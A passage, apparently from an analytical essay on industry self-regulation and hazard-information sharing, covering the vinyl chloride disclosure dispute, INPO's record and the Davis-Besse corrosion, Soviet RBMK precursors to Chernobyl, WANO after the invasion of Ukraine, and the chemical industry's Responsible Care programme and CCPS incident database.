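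Association representatives met NIOSH on 17 July. The association's own notes, which its vice president Best (1973) circulated three days later, record that a NIOSH official asked about the results and that an ICI doctor gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. Soffritti and colleagues, however, write that the representatives did not mention the cancers at 250 ppm. In 1974, NIOSH staff could not confirm the association's account from their own notes or memories, and one official wrote that nobody there had known of the findings before 22 January that year.

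Best's notes deserve considerable weight because he wrote them within days, for members who already knew the figure, and before the deaths in Kentucky gave the association an urgent reason to defend itself. The ICI doctor probably did mention the figure, but Best recorded him as also saying that there was no reason so far to suspect any threat to human health, and that the sponsors would publish in late 1974. A Union Carbide memo written two days after the meeting welcomed the reduced chance of "precipitous action by NIOSH". If the officials did hear the figure, they should have seen that it was below the legal limit, but the companies had presented it in a way that made this easy to miss, and workers learned nothing from the meeting.

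### The industry's defence

R. N. Wheeler of Union Carbide defended the companies in his late-1970s review, *Vinyl Chloride Toxicology*. He argued that they had told NIOSH about the tumours in mid-1973, that nobody could have detected an excess of the liver cancer among workers before 1974, and that faster action would have revealed the danger at most a year sooner. Wheeler had helped plan the industry's research and attended the July meeting, so he was also defending his own conduct.

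His estimate of a year is about right for the secrecy agreement alone, since fourteen months passed between the November meeting and Goodrich's announcement. That delay still mattered, because the government cut the limit from 500 to 50 ppm within eleven weeks of the announcement and later cut it to 1 ppm. But Dow's scientists had recommended about 50 ppm in 1961, and when an outside committee considered adopting that figure in 1966, manufacturers objected that it was too low. Measured from 1966, the delay was much longer than a year.

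Wheeler's claim about the deaths is harder to accept. His own table lists eleven cases of the cancer from 1961 to 1973: six at Goodrich, three at Goodyear and one each at Union Carbide and Firestone. He gives the national rate as 0.14 cases per million people, apparently per year. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 workers in the industry's main study would have had about 0.02 cases over those thirteen years. Doctors often misdiagnosed the disease, so they may have recognised some of the eleven only later. Still, the excess was enormous, and the companies could have found it sooner by pooling their medical records. In July 1973 they had only just begun an industry-wide study of deaths.

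What the companies did after the danger became public is easier to defend. Soffritti and colleagues report that they responded promptly, including by paying for cancer tests, and later complied with the much lower limit. The industry had challenged the new standard in court and predicted that it could cost up to $90 billion and eliminate up to 2 million jobs, but compliance cost $278 million.

### Safeguards against concealment

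INPO's promise of secrecy looks much like the chemical companies'. The NRC may not release an INPO report without INPO's consent, just as American manufacturers could not release Maltoni's results without the consent of the European sponsors. The main difference is that the law separately requires utilities to report events to the NRC, which publishes them. The public can therefore learn about an accident at a member's plant even if INPO keeps its analysis private.

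A reporting duty is not enough. The chemical companies planned to volunteer nothing about the European study even though they had a mandatory request from NIOSH, and NIOSH had no independent way to find out what they knew. An NRC inspector can read what INPO told a utility and check whether the utility reported anything serious. Regulators of other industries could have a similar right to read what firms share with one another, without having to publish it. Firms should also report to the regulator in writing. The dispute over the July meeting lasted because the companies gave the crucial figure only in conversation, if they gave it at all.

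Confidentiality agreements should let companies warn their own workers. INPO's lessons are meant for people who work inside the plants, who would be among the first in danger. At Goodrich, men climbed into the reaction tanks to chip plastic off the walls while their employer was bound to keep the animal results within the company. The sponsors could have let each firm warn its workers and still kept the detailed data confidential until the study was finished. A fixed release date would also have prevented them from delaying publication indefinitely.

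These safeguards work best for hazards that someone can describe as an event or a test result. A slow decline in management, like the one at Peach Bottom, may not trigger any duty to report. The plant's neighbours may hear nothing about it until something goes wrong, unless the NRC's inspectors notice it or take it up after reading INPO's evaluation.

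## Whether INPO made American reactors safer

American reactors run much more reliably than they did when the utilities founded INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh as saying that today's safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does". Nieh has a reason to praise the industry's efforts, because he has cited its safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. But *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), a study of how the industry responds to accidents, also calls INPO extraordinarily effective.

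The improvement in American reactor safety is easy to document, but it is much harder to tell how much of it INPO caused, because every U.S. company with a commercial reactor belongs to INPO, leaving no nonmembers for comparison.

### Shutdowns, output and radiation dose since 1980

A scram is an emergency shutdown of a reactor. In 1980 the average plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year's running, according to the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) reported that the industry had cut these scrams by almost 90 percent by 1995, which leaves a little under one a year per plant. NukeWorker's unofficial tally, *Operating Reactor Scrams*, gives a recent average of 41 a year nationwide, or about 0.4 per reactor, even though it also includes shutdowns that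 operators trigger by hand.

A plant's capability factor is the share of its maximum output that it was able to supply. The factor rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6 percent. By the end of 2024 the median was above 93 percent, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's national report. INPO also describes the industry's collective radiation dose, the total received by everyone working at the plants, as steady and near its all-time low.

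Progress has sometimes stalled. In 1989 the NRC found that six of its seven indicators, including the number of significant events, had levelled off or become slightly worse, while automatic scrams continued to fall. *A limit to improvement?* (2000), in Nuclear Engineering International, questioned whether WANO's worldwide figures could improve much more. Capability factors reached a record in 2015, but NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that only 79 percent of American reactors met their goal for reducing unplanned shutdowns that year.

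Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities acted to reverse the trend. INPO also wants to cut "consequential events" caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering to half their 2021 number, but admits that this is "proving to be challenging".

In its latest ratings, for 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. For 2024, it put 85 of 94 in the top category, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

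### How far the figures measure safety

Scrams are a fairly trustworthy measure because a utility can hardly hide that a reactor has stopped. Counts of smaller incidents are less reliable. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear*, a study of French power stations, points out that they may go undetected, and that managers have reasons both to report them and to conceal them. If reports of minor incidents fall, the plants may be safer or the managers may be less candid.

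Counting scrams can also affect how operators behave. In September 1989 INPO's president complained to the NRC that overemphasizing scrams and forced outages could lead operators into unsafe practices. A crew that knows shutdowns count against it may hesitate to shut down a reactor when it should.

The capability factor is even weaker evidence of safety. After Three Mile Island, many operators began refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12. A plant that does this spends less time shut down and so has a higher capability factor, even if it is no safer.

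The chance of a severe accident matters most, but such accidents are too rare to show much about whether INPO reduced it. American reactors had one, Three Mile Island, in about 400 reactor-years of operation up to 1979, and have had none as serious in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since. If the risk had never changed and one such accident was going to happen at some point in those 4,900 reactor-years, the chance of its falling in the first 400 would be 400/4,900, or about 1 in 12. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out luck. The comparison is also biased in INPO's favour, because the utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, so the period before INPO was bound to include one.

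The risk of a severe accident probably fell, since reactors now have far fewer of the disturbances that can start one. But this is an inference from lesser events, and it assumes that they share causes with severe accidents.

### Other reasons for the improvement

Most of the fall in scrams came before 1995. Market competition cannot have caused that early decline, because utilities did not begin selling reactors to independent power companies until the late 1990s.

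The NRC's tougher rules are a stronger candidate, since they arrived at about the same time as INPO. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) tests whether regulatory scrutiny goes with safer operation by comparing reactors whose operating licences took different lengths of time to review. A 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events each month once the reactor was running. All these reactors came under INPO, so its existence alone can't explain the differences between them. Reactors with long reviews may differ from others in design or ownership, although the result held when the study controlled for many such factors. The study covers scrutiny before a plant opens, so it provides only indirect evidence about the rules the NRC imposed on working plants after 1979.

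Utilities were also gaining experience. Many American reactors were only a few years old in 1980, and their staff were still learning what tended to break. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* (Cooper, 2012), a critical study of the industry, found that it had not learned by doing in construction, since reactors became more expensive as it built more of them. But a construction project ends, while a plant's staff can work with the same machine for decades. They would very likely have become better at running it even without INPO.

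Some of the worst plants closed, which raises the average even if no other plant improves. Cooper found that economics was the most frequent direct cause of early retirement, and that owners most often reconsidered the economics because of a safety problem. The effect of closures is probably modest. If 100 reactors have a capability factor of 80 percent and another ten have a factor of 50 percent, closing the ten raises the average from 77 to 80 percent and leaves the median unchanged. The actual rise since 1980 is about 30 points.

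Competition and consolidation matter more for the years after 1997. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) studied the period when utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors and the three largest companies came to control a third of its nuclear capacity. They found that these changes were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. If the sales caused a gain of that size at nearly half the reactors, they would account for perhaps four or five of the roughly 11 percentage points that the industry's capability factor has gained since 1997.

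### Whether selling a plant made it safer

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found the opposite. The sales offered a natural comparison, because about half of the reactors changed hands while the rest stayed with utilities whose prices the states controlled. Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the plants that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. In its simplest form, the number of unsafe events at plant i in period t is

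events = aᵢ + bₜ + β · soldᵢₜ + error

The term aᵢ accounts for permanent differences between plants, such as design, and bₜ accounts for whatever affects all plants in period t. The variable soldᵢₜ is 1 once the plant has a new owner and 0 before, so β is the effect of the sale.

The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman thinks this is because an independent company loses large profits whenever its reactor is shut, whereas a regulated utility could recover its costs from customers. The individual estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

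Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. A result that depends on two years is a weak basis for claiming that competition made plants safer. Still, neither study found that plants became more dangerous under profit-seeking owners, even though those plants ran for more of the year.

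This is the best-designed research on the causes of American reactor safety, but it cannot detect INPO's effect. INPO covered both the sold and unsold plants, so whatever it achieved for the industry as a whole is part of bₜ, along with the effects of new federal rules and growing experience. Hausman also warns that the results depend on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

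### Looking for INPO's own effect

Khan (1998) used a computer simulation to study this question in *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Khan modelled how information flows through INPO and the industry, and connected this model to an existing one of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that MIT research from that year, presumably this thesis, showed INPO's work leading to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

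A simulation like this can show how INPO might improve a plant and which steps matter most, but not that INPO did improve plants, because the modeller has to decide beforehand how strongly a plant responds to what its staff learn. If the modeller assumes that plants use the information, the simulated plants will perform better.

INPO's own evidence consists mostly of comparisons of performance before and after it acted. Between 1999 and 2003, for example, main generator failures doubled, and the scrams they caused rose from an average of two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams to review generators in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance improved. In 2016 it identified a worsening trend in events involving basic operating skills. Over the next two years it made more than 20 visits to the plants responsible, and it credits the visits and a related report with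 a lasting improvement.

These visits may well have worked. But INPO steps in when a trend looks bad, and some bad trends are partly due to chance and would fade without a visit. If generators cause two scrams a year on average, chance alone will produce five or more in about one year in 20. INPO tracks many kinds of equipment and human error, so at any time a few are likely to look bad by chance. INPO could measure how much its visits help by listing the plants that need one and choosing at random which to visit first.

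There is also little public research on whether plants learn from one another's events. Researchers could test this by checking whether the faults described in INPO's reports became rarer at other plants faster than similar faults that INPO had not written about. INPO holds the event reports and the dates of its warnings, so outsiders can't do the analysis without its cooperation.

Even perfect data might not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because INPO and the NRC depend on each other. Suppose that a utility fixes a fault only because INPO has explained it and the NRC could punish neglect. If either were missing, the fault would remain, so the whole benefit depends on each of them and cannot sensibly be divided. The timing of the improvement, and the cases in which INPO's warnings led plants to find real faults, make it likely that INPO contributed substantially. The evidence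 does not show that INPO would have done so without the NRC, or that the NRC could not have achieved much of the same improvement with more inspectors.

### Davis-Besse, February 2002

The most serious known failure of the system came at Davis-Besse, the plant where a stuck valve had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 for routine refuelling and maintenance, and workers inspecting it found that corrosion had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel.

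The lid is made of ordinary steel about six inches thick, with a thin lining of stainless steel. The control rods pass through it in tubes called nozzles. At Davis-Besse the nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack after long exposure to hot reactor water. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. When water leaks through a cracked nozzle and evaporates, the acid left behind can become concentrated enough to dissolve ordinary steel. At Davis-Besse it had dissolved all six inches in places, leaving only the stainless steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

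If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole and needed its emergency pumps, as at Three Mile Island. Blandford and May report considerable concern about whether a rupture would also have interfered with shutting the reactor down, because the hole was close to the control rods. The event was eventually rated Level 3, a "serious incident", on the international scale, where Three Mile Island is Level 5.

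Much of what the plant needed to know was already available. Engineers knew that Alloy 600 tended to crack. In 1998 the industry had set up a programme at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, to deal with deteriorating materials in this type of reactor. Plants abroad had had problems with similar nozzles. But an NRC task force found that some of this foreign experience was not widely known in the American industry or at the NRC, and that people had sometimes wrongly decided it did not apply to American reactors.

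Several signs of corrosion also appeared at Davis-Besse itself. Blandford and May think the company, FirstEnergy, probably failed to act on them because it put production ahead of safety. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the NRC.

Blandford and May consider the incident a management failure by INPO as well as by FirstEnergy and the NRC. INPO's evaluations of the plant are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its inspectors overlooked the corrosion or raised concerns that the company ignored. Either would reflect badly on INPO. If confidentiality makes plant staff as frank as INPO believes, its inspectors should have had a better chance than the NRC of finding the corrosion. If they did find it, INPO still did not get the reactor shut down.

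The usual performance figures would not have revealed the corrosion. Corrosion under acid deposits causes no scrams until something breaks, and a plant that puts off a long inspection will have a higher capability factor in the meantime.

The NRC's task force on Davis-Besse made 51 recommendations, on matters such as cracking, inspections and the use of operating experience in training, and the commissioners approved all but two. In 2003 INPO began sending specialist teams to plants with this type of reactor to examine how they controlled boric acid and managed Alloy 600. INPO had already asked every station to discuss Davis-Besse, and in November 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture.

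In spring 2003, inspectors at the South Texas Project nuclear plant found what looked like boron deposits on the underside of a reactor vessel, where nobody had expected a leak. Blandford and May give much of the credit to better visual inspection methods that the industry had developed after Davis-Besse.

They also notice a broader pattern in which the industry has more often adopted lessons that made plants run more efficiently, such as standard operating procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. INPO's record fits this pattern. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million, so a utility has a strong financial reason to follow advice that prevents scrams. It has much less reason to shut down a reactor that is running well to look under the deposits on its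 lid.

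## WANO and sharing between countries

American utilities share hazard information in a country where the NRC regulates every commercial reactor and a mutual insurer backs INPO's judgments. WANO has members in more than thirty countries with different regulators, insurers and courts, and some of their governments are enemies. WANO is therefore the best available test of whether operators will warn one another without a common regulator and insurer.

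The Chernobyl accident, which prompted WANO's founding, had precursors at other Soviet reactors of the same type. One government controlled all of these reactors, but the lessons did not reach the people who needed them.

### Leningrad, 1975, and Ignalina, 1983

The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water boils as it flows past fuel set in a stack of graphite. Water absorbs neutrons, so when more of it turns to steam, the chain reaction can speed up and boil more water. Control rods slow the reaction, but each RBMK rod had graphite hanging below it. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and power there rose before the absorbing part of the rod reached it. If nearly all the rods were up, the emergency shutdown could at first increase the power.

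The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations' nuclear body. Its safety advisers' second report on Chernobyl, INSAG-7, includes a Soviet commission's findings on what the authorities knew before the accident.

On 30 November 1975, an accident at Leningrad Unit 1 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but specialists working for the responsible ministry understood that the reactor's design was to blame. By May 1976 some of them were calling for a faster shutdown system, yet nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real cause.

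Before the Leningrad accident, the crew there had been running the reactor with too few control rods in the core. The Chernobyl crew did the same in April 1986. Their rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, and a later calculation put the figure at 8 just before the Chernobyl accident. They thought the limit was there to keep power even across the core, and did not know that the reactor became dangerously unstable below it, which they might have learned from a frank account of the Leningrad accident.

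Engineers discovered the fault in the rods in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later. This time the chief designer did inform the other RBMK plants. He promised design changes and recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully. The changes and the limit never came, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The recommended limit was also too weak, since it would have let operators keep the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

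The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive in the accident on 26 April 1986, although the exact trigger may never be known. But when Soviet experts explained the accident to other countries in Vienna that August, they left out the fault in the rods and blamed the operators. The advisers' first report gave that account prominence. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. An international body that relies on what a country chooses to report can be misled, which is a good reason to send inspectors as well.

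### An association founded in Moscow

On 15 May 1989, nearly all of the world's 150 or so nuclear operators met in Moscow to sign WANO's charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. They came from 31 countries on both sides of the Cold War. Lord Marshall, head of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us." The founders were again relying on the hostage argument. They also hoped to improve the industry's public image, which an association can do without making reactors safer.

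Many of WANO's programmes copied INPO's (World Nuclear News, *Two decades of WANO*), but they took years to build. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary. It published its first Significant Operating Experience Report, the type that makes recommendations, in 1998 (WANO, *Our history*), while INPO was issuing its own by 1982, three years after its founding. WANO's central operating experience team, based in Paris, dates from 2000 (WANO, 2019).

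WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors. It collects and screens their event reports and publishes its analyses on a members-only website. Regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo organise the peer reviews, and an office in London coordinates them. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, each centre has its own board and supplies three members of WANO's main board. The regional structure gave operators from rival blocs a centre they could trust, but it also meant that plants dealt mostly with their own region. Two centres first reviewed a plant together in February 2017, when Paris and Moscow both sent people to Rovno, in Ukraine.

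A review team reports to the plant's senior management, and WANO does not publish the findings. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative defends this secrecy by saying it lets reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright" with weak plants. He contrasts WANO with the IAEA, which must publish the findings of its own inspection missions. INPO makes the same argument for secrecy, and WANO has no better evidence for it. The public also has less protection in some countries than in the United States, because a WANO member's duty to report events publicly depends on national law.

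### WANO's powers compared with INPO's

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US company with a commercial reactor | Operators of nuclear plants worldwide |
| Inspections | A full review about every four years, with a smaller visit in between | A full review every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Recommendations | Members must comply with those in the top two levels of report | Members are "expected to implement" those in Significant Operating Experience Reports |
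| Checks on the response | Inspection teams judge whether it has worked | Peer review teams do the same |
| Insurance | The utilities' mutual covers only INPO members and considers their ratings | No insurer plays this part for all members |
| Regulator | The NRC reads INPO's evaluations and can close a plant | Each country has its own, and WANO has no direct tie to any government |
| If a member resists | INPO can go to the chief executive and then the directors | WANO relies on senior managers and pressure from other members |

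WANO's procedures are nearly the same as INPO's, and INPO's full reviews of American plants also count as WANO reviews. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes a second kind of report, which members only have to review and act on where it applies, much like INPO's lower-level reports.

WANO differs from INPO mainly in what happens to a member that ignores its advice. Chief executives compare their plants' performance at WANO's general meetings, so an executive can feel embarrassed there, as at INPO's annual conference. But embarrassment achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and WANO can hope for similar help only in countries with a strong regulator. Blandford and May doubted that INPO's model could extend across the world, because countries differ in their laws, policies and priorities.

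Expulsion, like withholding reports, would be a poor threat because it would make an accident at a badly run reactor more likely.

### The flood at Le Blayais and the flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its power supplies, and three reactors melted down. Le Blayais, a plant in France, had flooded in 1999 without releasing any radioactivity. Blandford and May treat that flood as a precursor. They also object to calling both floods once-in-a-thousand-year events, which makes them sound too rare to worry about.

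A site that floods once in a thousand years on average has about a 4 percent chance of flooding during forty years of operation. If 200 sites face the same risk independently, one of them will flood about every five years. An operator may therefore never see a flood at its own plant, even though floods are fairly frequent across the industry. Sharing between countries should be most valuable for rare hazards like this, because even a large country has too few sites to learn from its own floods.

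But Blandford and May write that people had foreseen the possibility of an event like the one at Fukushima and disregarded it, so ignorance was not the main problem. More attention to Le Blayais might have strengthened the case for better flood defences, but WANO could not order its Japanese member to pay for them.

WANO was also poorly placed to raise the matter because its work centred on how staff run a plant, whereas flood defences depend mostly on where and how a company builds one. Blandford and May point out that many lessons from accidents do not concern operations, and they wanted international cooperation to extend beyond INPO and WANO to research bodies such as the Electric Power Research Institute.

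After the accident, 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries formed a commission to reform WANO. It proposed extending reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design. It also wanted a stronger organisation, and in 2013 WANO raised the status of its London office.

WANO's reviews became more frequent. An undated IAEA page says WANO earlier aimed to review each reactor at least every six years, and WANO's *Peer review* describes the move to every four years. By 2003 WANO had completed 200 reviews in eleven years, or about 18 a year. In 2014 it did 46, plus 27 follow-ups, according to WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* (2014). At that rate it could visit 184 stations every four years, enough to cover 460 reactors if the average station has two or three.

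Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported that members now have to host these reviews, although WANO may accept an equally rigorous review by another organisation. WANO also examines companies' head offices, where executives are likely to decide on spending for flood defences. These reforms address real weaknesses, but it is hard to judge how much safer they have made any plant. WANO publishes the number of reviews, but not their findings or whether the owners fixed the problems.

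### The Moscow centre after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Five weeks later, WANO's board moved Energoatom, which operates Ukraine's nuclear power plants, from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The move had begun before the war. Energoatom had agreed in October 2019 that Paris would conduct its reviews from 2022, and the Moscow centre's chairman had signed the agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

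The Chornobyl plant, which no longer produces electricity, also moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. Russian troops had occupied the plant early in the war. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, the plant complains that the Moscow centre never condemned Russia's actions, but says the plant will remain in WANO and continue to share experience. Czech plants also once belonged to the Moscow centre's region. In March 2026 one of them, Temelín, hosted a seminar supported by the Paris centre, according to Chornobyl NPP.

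The Moscow centre has kept working with a different group of countries. In April 2026 it held a meeting on repair documents at Russia's Novovoronezh plant, with participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus (Construction World, *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*, 2026). Belarusian NPP (2026) reported that its specialists had taken part in one of the centre's peer reviews.

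This separation makes it harder to share technical experience. Ukraine and several other countries that once worked through Moscow run Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors, and Russia has long experience with the same designs. Engineers at these plants have the most to learn from their Russian counterparts, but now meet them less often than engineers from elsewhere.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge reviews within the Moscow group. According to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*, a 13-person team from the centre inspected Russia's floating nuclear plant, and the state company Rosatom announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The announcement may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the team's report.

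China may soon have a regional centre. WANO's members voted in February 2019 to open an office in Shanghai, mainly because Asia was building about two-thirds of the world's new reactors, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The office opened in November 2021. It has 68 staff but is not yet a full regional centre, as it is in the second of three planned stages, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. Chinese operators currently have seats on WANO's board through both Moscow and Tokyo, which gives them working ties with both centres.

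### Whether Russian and Western operators still exchange reports

Russian and Western operators still belong to the same reporting system. Alexander Shutikov, the head of the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, sits on WANO's board with the head of INPO and a senior executive of the French utility EDF. The director of the Moscow centre joined the directors of other centres at board meetings in Budapest in October 2025, according to Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025). WANO still offers all members access to its archive of events at other plants.

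Some event reports therefore likely still pass between them. But WANO does not publish the reports or say how many each country files, so outsiders can't tell whether Russian plants report as much, or as frankly, as they did before 2022. The Leningrad accident shows why frankness matters, because other operators heard about the accident but not its real cause.

Attendance at WANO's meetings has held up. More than 400 people from 38 countries came to the general meeting in Tokyo in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was one of the hosts, and the next meeting will be in Shanghai in 2028. Common danger has kept operators in one association through a war between two members' countries, at least partly because they give up little by staying. A report on a faulty pump rarely reveals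 military secrets, and neither side would gain from an accident at the other's plant.

The limits are clearest at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces seized in March 2022. World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership* reports that Russia set up a company to run the plant, first under a former director of Russia's Balakovo plant. Energoatom still considers the plant its own and has set aside money for workers who refuse to join the Russian company. In their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations* (2026), ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European regulators, condemn the seizure and Russia's military activity at and near nuclear sites as violations of basic safety principles.

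An accident at Zaporizhzhia would harm every nuclear operator, including Rosenergoatom, so the company has the same interest in preventing one as it had before the war, but it does not command the Russian army. WANO can send an operator a report about a failed diesel generator, and its inspectors can ask what the operator did in response, but it has no influence over a government that is willing to fight around a reactor.

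## Responsible Care and self-regulation without penalties

WANO cannot fine an operator or close its plant, but it sends inspectors. The American chemical industry's first attempt to regulate itself had neither penalties nor inspectors.

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself because of the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites industry polls in which the share of Americans who viewed chemical companies favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Bhopal was the most prominent of several events behind the decline. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished its owner from the rest of the industry.

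In October 1989, members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, ratified Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to adopt. The association had handled the vinyl chloride agreement under an earlier name, and is now the American Chemistry Council. Responsible Care was meant to improve members' safety and environmental performance, and so improve the public's opinion of them.

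The second aim was probably the stronger motive. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, compares chemical companies with drug companies. A 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States, but the public thought fairly well of drug companies, and the companies saw no need for a code.

### What the codes required

Responsible Care began with ten guiding principles and six codes that listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered process safety, employees' health and safety, pollution, the distribution of chemicals, relations with neighbours and emergency services, and "product stewardship", which extends a company's responsibility to what its suppliers and customers do.

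The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, companies had no deadline, and only the consultant who compiled the answers knew how any one company was doing.

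Responsible Care required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To test this, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

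The association gradually became stricter. In 1996 its board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began passing the names of lagging companies to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the codes and show every member the ranking. Companies could also ask a team of industry managers and outsiders to verify their systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team would check that a company had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and chose who could read it.

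One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it never expelled anyone.

### Where chemical companies share incidents

Responsible Care is a code of conduct, not a system for sharing information about incidents. Members met often to discuss good practice, but their reports to the association covered their progress in adopting the codes. They now also report process safety incidents, such as fires, explosions and leaks. The American Chemistry Council's *Process Safety* explains that the more serious incidents get a severity score from 0 to 135, so that companies can compare their records. A company can see from these scores that it is doing worse than others, but not why another plant's reactor overheated.

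Industry leaders asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to create the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in 1985, according to a CCPS timeline (2025). CCPS now has more than 300 corporate members, in industries including oil, food, software and AI.

In 1995 a group of sponsors of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) asked for a shared incident database. *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*, by Vaughan and Kelly, describes how it worked at first. Exxon licensed its own incident software to the Center for free, and twenty-four companies took part, including Dow, DuPont, Shell and Union Carbide. Each had to contribute between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales. Only contributors could use the database, which discouraged free riding, although the minimum contribution was low.

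A report describes what happened, what the company learned and what it changed. It also classifies the equipment, what triggered the incident and the phase of operation, such as start-up. The CCPS's *PSID Tutorial* shows that a report in the older version of the database had to state whether anyone died, but not how many. An administrator checked each report, sent any questions to the company and then destroyed all records of the report's source. The database left out the month, day and city of the accident.

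Anonymity makes it easier for companies to contribute. Sepeda writes in *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases* that some companies do not want their names attached to an incident, sometimes for valid reasons and sometimes out of habit. But once the records are gone, an engineer at another plant cannot call to ask about a missing detail the way INPO's analysts do. Companies could also leave out incidents that might lead to lawsuits or were "otherwise sensitive", and these probably include many of the worst.

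CCPS's shared incident database has stayed small. After more than two decades it held more than 830 incidents, or about 40 a year at most (Forrester, 2021, *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now*). CCPS's undated *Project Scope* gives a total of over 710. By comparison, INPO was receiving more than 2,000 entries a year by 2007, and Exxon's own database already held nearly 10,000 incidents when the shared one began. CCPS wanted only incidents that offered lessons, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Even so, 24 companies sending the minimum would have produced between 24 and 240 reports a year, and the actual number is near the bottom of that range.

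CCPS's *Participation in PSID*, last updated in May 2024, still says only that each company "should" submit at least one incident a year. Government bodies cannot join, and participants may use the reports only within their own companies unless CCPS agrees otherwise. So the database has no equivalent of the NRC inspector who reads INPO's findings.

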